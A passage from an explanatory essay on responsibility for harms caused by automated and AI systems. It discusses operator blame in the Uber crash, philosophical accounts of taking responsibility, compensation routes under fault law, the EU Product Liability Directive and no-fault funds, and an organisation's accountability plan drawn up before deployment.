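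News coverage concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, which were real, but Elish argues that the automation contributed to them. People outside the cockpit had set it up to fly the plane so much of the time that pilots had little practice flying by hand in these conditions, and to return control to them when they most needed that practice.

Elish examined a handful of famous accidents, so her work shows that blame can be misplaced in this way but not how often it is. Her argument does not require operators to be innocent, and Vasquez should not have been watching her phone. But Uber had given her a long and monotonous task, with no colleague to keep her alert and no working emergency brake, and prosecutors charged only her. Participants in the drone experiment felt less responsible when the AI left them only one option, but outsiders who see only the crash may blame the operator just as much.

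Before blaming an operator, an investigator should ask what the operator could have done with the time and information she had. The investigator should then find out who decided how much time and information to give her.

### Taking responsibility for a harm that was nobody's fault

Some harms will be left for which nobody deserves blame, even after investigators have traced all the carelessness. Some philosophers think that a person can take responsibility for these. The idea comes from a puzzle about agent-regret, the regret a person feels at having caused harm, even blamelessly. Williams's lorry driver, who kills a child through no fault of his own, is right to feel it, but it is hard to say why if he was not responsible for the death.

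Enoch (2011), in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, argues that the driver was not responsible but may have a duty to become responsible, by taking responsibility. His regret is appropriate because it reflects that duty. Enoch thinks people can take responsibility in this way only for things at the edge of their own agency, such as the accidental results of their actions or what their young children do. A parent can take responsibility for a window her toddler broke, but nobody alive today can take responsibility for Thomas Jefferson's ownership of slaves, because it is too remote from anything they did.

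Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and holds that the driver is already answerable. In his view, a person must answer for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against harms of that kind, even if she fulfilled the duty perfectly. The driver could say only that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control, but he must not tell the parents that it has nothing to do with him.

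If a self-driving lorry hits the child instead, many people meet both conditions. Engineers wrote the software, testers looked for weaknesses, designers chose which alerts the user would see, and the user started the trip. Kiener therefore thinks AI creates an abundance of responsibility and the difficulty is managing it. But he is writing about explanation, so his view is compatible with Matthias's claim that nobody deserves blame.

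Having many answerable people does little for the parents if each one refers them to another. Kiener (2025) also defends a power to take responsibility, which he compares with promising. Someone involved in building or using the system can say that she takes responsibility, and thereby oblige herself to explain, apologise and follow up. The family can then hold that particular person to her obligation or release her from it.

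Critics doubt that people can take responsibility at will, and they have a strong case about blame. Champagne and Tonkens proposed that a military commander could accept blame in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Kiener himself rejects this, because blaming a commander who was not at fault is inappropriate whatever she agreed to, and her agreement adds nothing if she was at fault.

There are also other doubts about explanation. The philosopher David Shoemaker thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. The lorry driver's accident reflects nothing about his judgement, and announcing afterwards that he takes responsibility can't change that. In practice, if taking responsibility is optional, everyone involved may decline. Kiener accepts that the gap may only narrow, not close, and suggests making answerability a condition of certain jobs. But then the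 duty comes from accepting the job and depends much less on anyone's choice after the harm.

*Moral Entanglement* separates three things people may mean by taking responsibility: accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling them. Most of the doubts concern fault, since nobody can become guilty by announcing it. But people often take on obligations, as a hospital director does by promising a family a full account within a month. This distinction may not cover every case, since Boll (2024) notes in *The Pluralist View of Taking Responsibility* that taking responsibility raises complications even when someone has clearly done wrong.

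A minister who says he "takes full responsibility" and does nothing else has not committed to anything that anyone could check. The family should ask what he will do now, and by when.

### Getting compensation

The law offers three main ways to pay someone whom a machine has harmed, and they differ most in what she has to prove.

| Remedy | What the injured person must show | Who pays | Main weakness |
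|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Someone failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm | The person or organisation at fault, or an employer | She gets nothing if everyone was careful |
| Product liability | A product was defective and caused the harm | Usually the manufacturer | It covers only some kinds of loss |
| Compensation fund | She suffered a harm that the fund covers | Everyone who contributes to the fund | It can pay without anyone explaining or changing anything |

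A claim based on fault suits Robodebt, where investigators found documents showing what officials knew, but it works poorly for an opaque system, because an injured person may not be able to tell which of five companies made the mistake. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would sometimes have let courts presume the link between a fault and an AI system's output, but abandoned it in 2025.

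The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Matthias imagined a robot dog that learns to gallop to save its battery, then runs into a small child. Under the directive, the child's family would have to show that the robot was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, but not that anyone could have predicted the galloping. The court must take into account the robot's ability to keep learning after it was sold. If the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume one if the family shows that it is likely.

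In most countries the manufacturer can still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence may protect it in the cases Matthias had in mind. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial loss. The executive stranded by the lift could not use it to recover his money. Someone with a false welfare debt could claim only if the debt had made her ill and she could show that a defective product was the cause.

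A compensation fund can pay injured people without proof that someone was at fault or that a product was defective. New Zealand has run one for accidents since 1974. It covers treatment and part of lost earnings, using taxes and levies on workers, employers and motorists. In return, people generally can't sue for compensation for the injuries it covers. A similar fund for AI could pay the paralysed patient within weeks, while engineers were still working out what the robot had done.

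Danaher would be content with such a fund for tragic choices. If it also covered other harms, it could remove a company's reason to be careful, although it could charge higher levies to companies with more claims. The fund would also need the power to demand companies' records. Otherwise the patient would be compensated but never find out why she was hurt, and the same robot would treat the next patient without being fixed.

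### What to settle before using the machine

An organisation can decide much of this in advance. Before the housing office switches on its software, it could write down who will do what after a wrongful refusal.

| Part | What to settle | What the housing office might decide |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Who speaks to the person harmed, and from which records | A named manager replies within five working days. The office keeps the application, the version of the software and the facts behind each refusal |
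| Blame | Who made each choice that could go wrong | The director answers for the rule and for the time allowed per file. A caseworker answers only for mistakes she had the means to catch |
| Compensation | Who pays before anyone has established fault | The office pays a fixed sum for each night outside, then recovers what it can from the supplier |
| Prevention | Who can stop the system, and when she must | The deputy director suspends a type of refusal once staff have confirmed three similar mistakes |

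The contract with the supplier has to support these promises. If the supplier can withhold its records as trade secrets, the manager won't have the information needed to explain the refusal. The office should also check that its insurance covers decisions made with software, and that the supplier could pay if a thousand people claimed at once.

A person using a chatbot for her own decisions can't negotiate such a contract. If she sends the message or makes the investment, she should assume that she will have to explain it and probably pay for any harm it causes.

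The office can test its arrangements before anyone is hurt. It could take one wrongful refusal from its trial, such as that of the woman whose name was still on a tenancy she had fled, and give staff a week to find out what decided her case, write to her, calculate what she is owed and correct the rule. If they are still waiting for answers from the supplier at the end of the week, the office is not ready to use the software.
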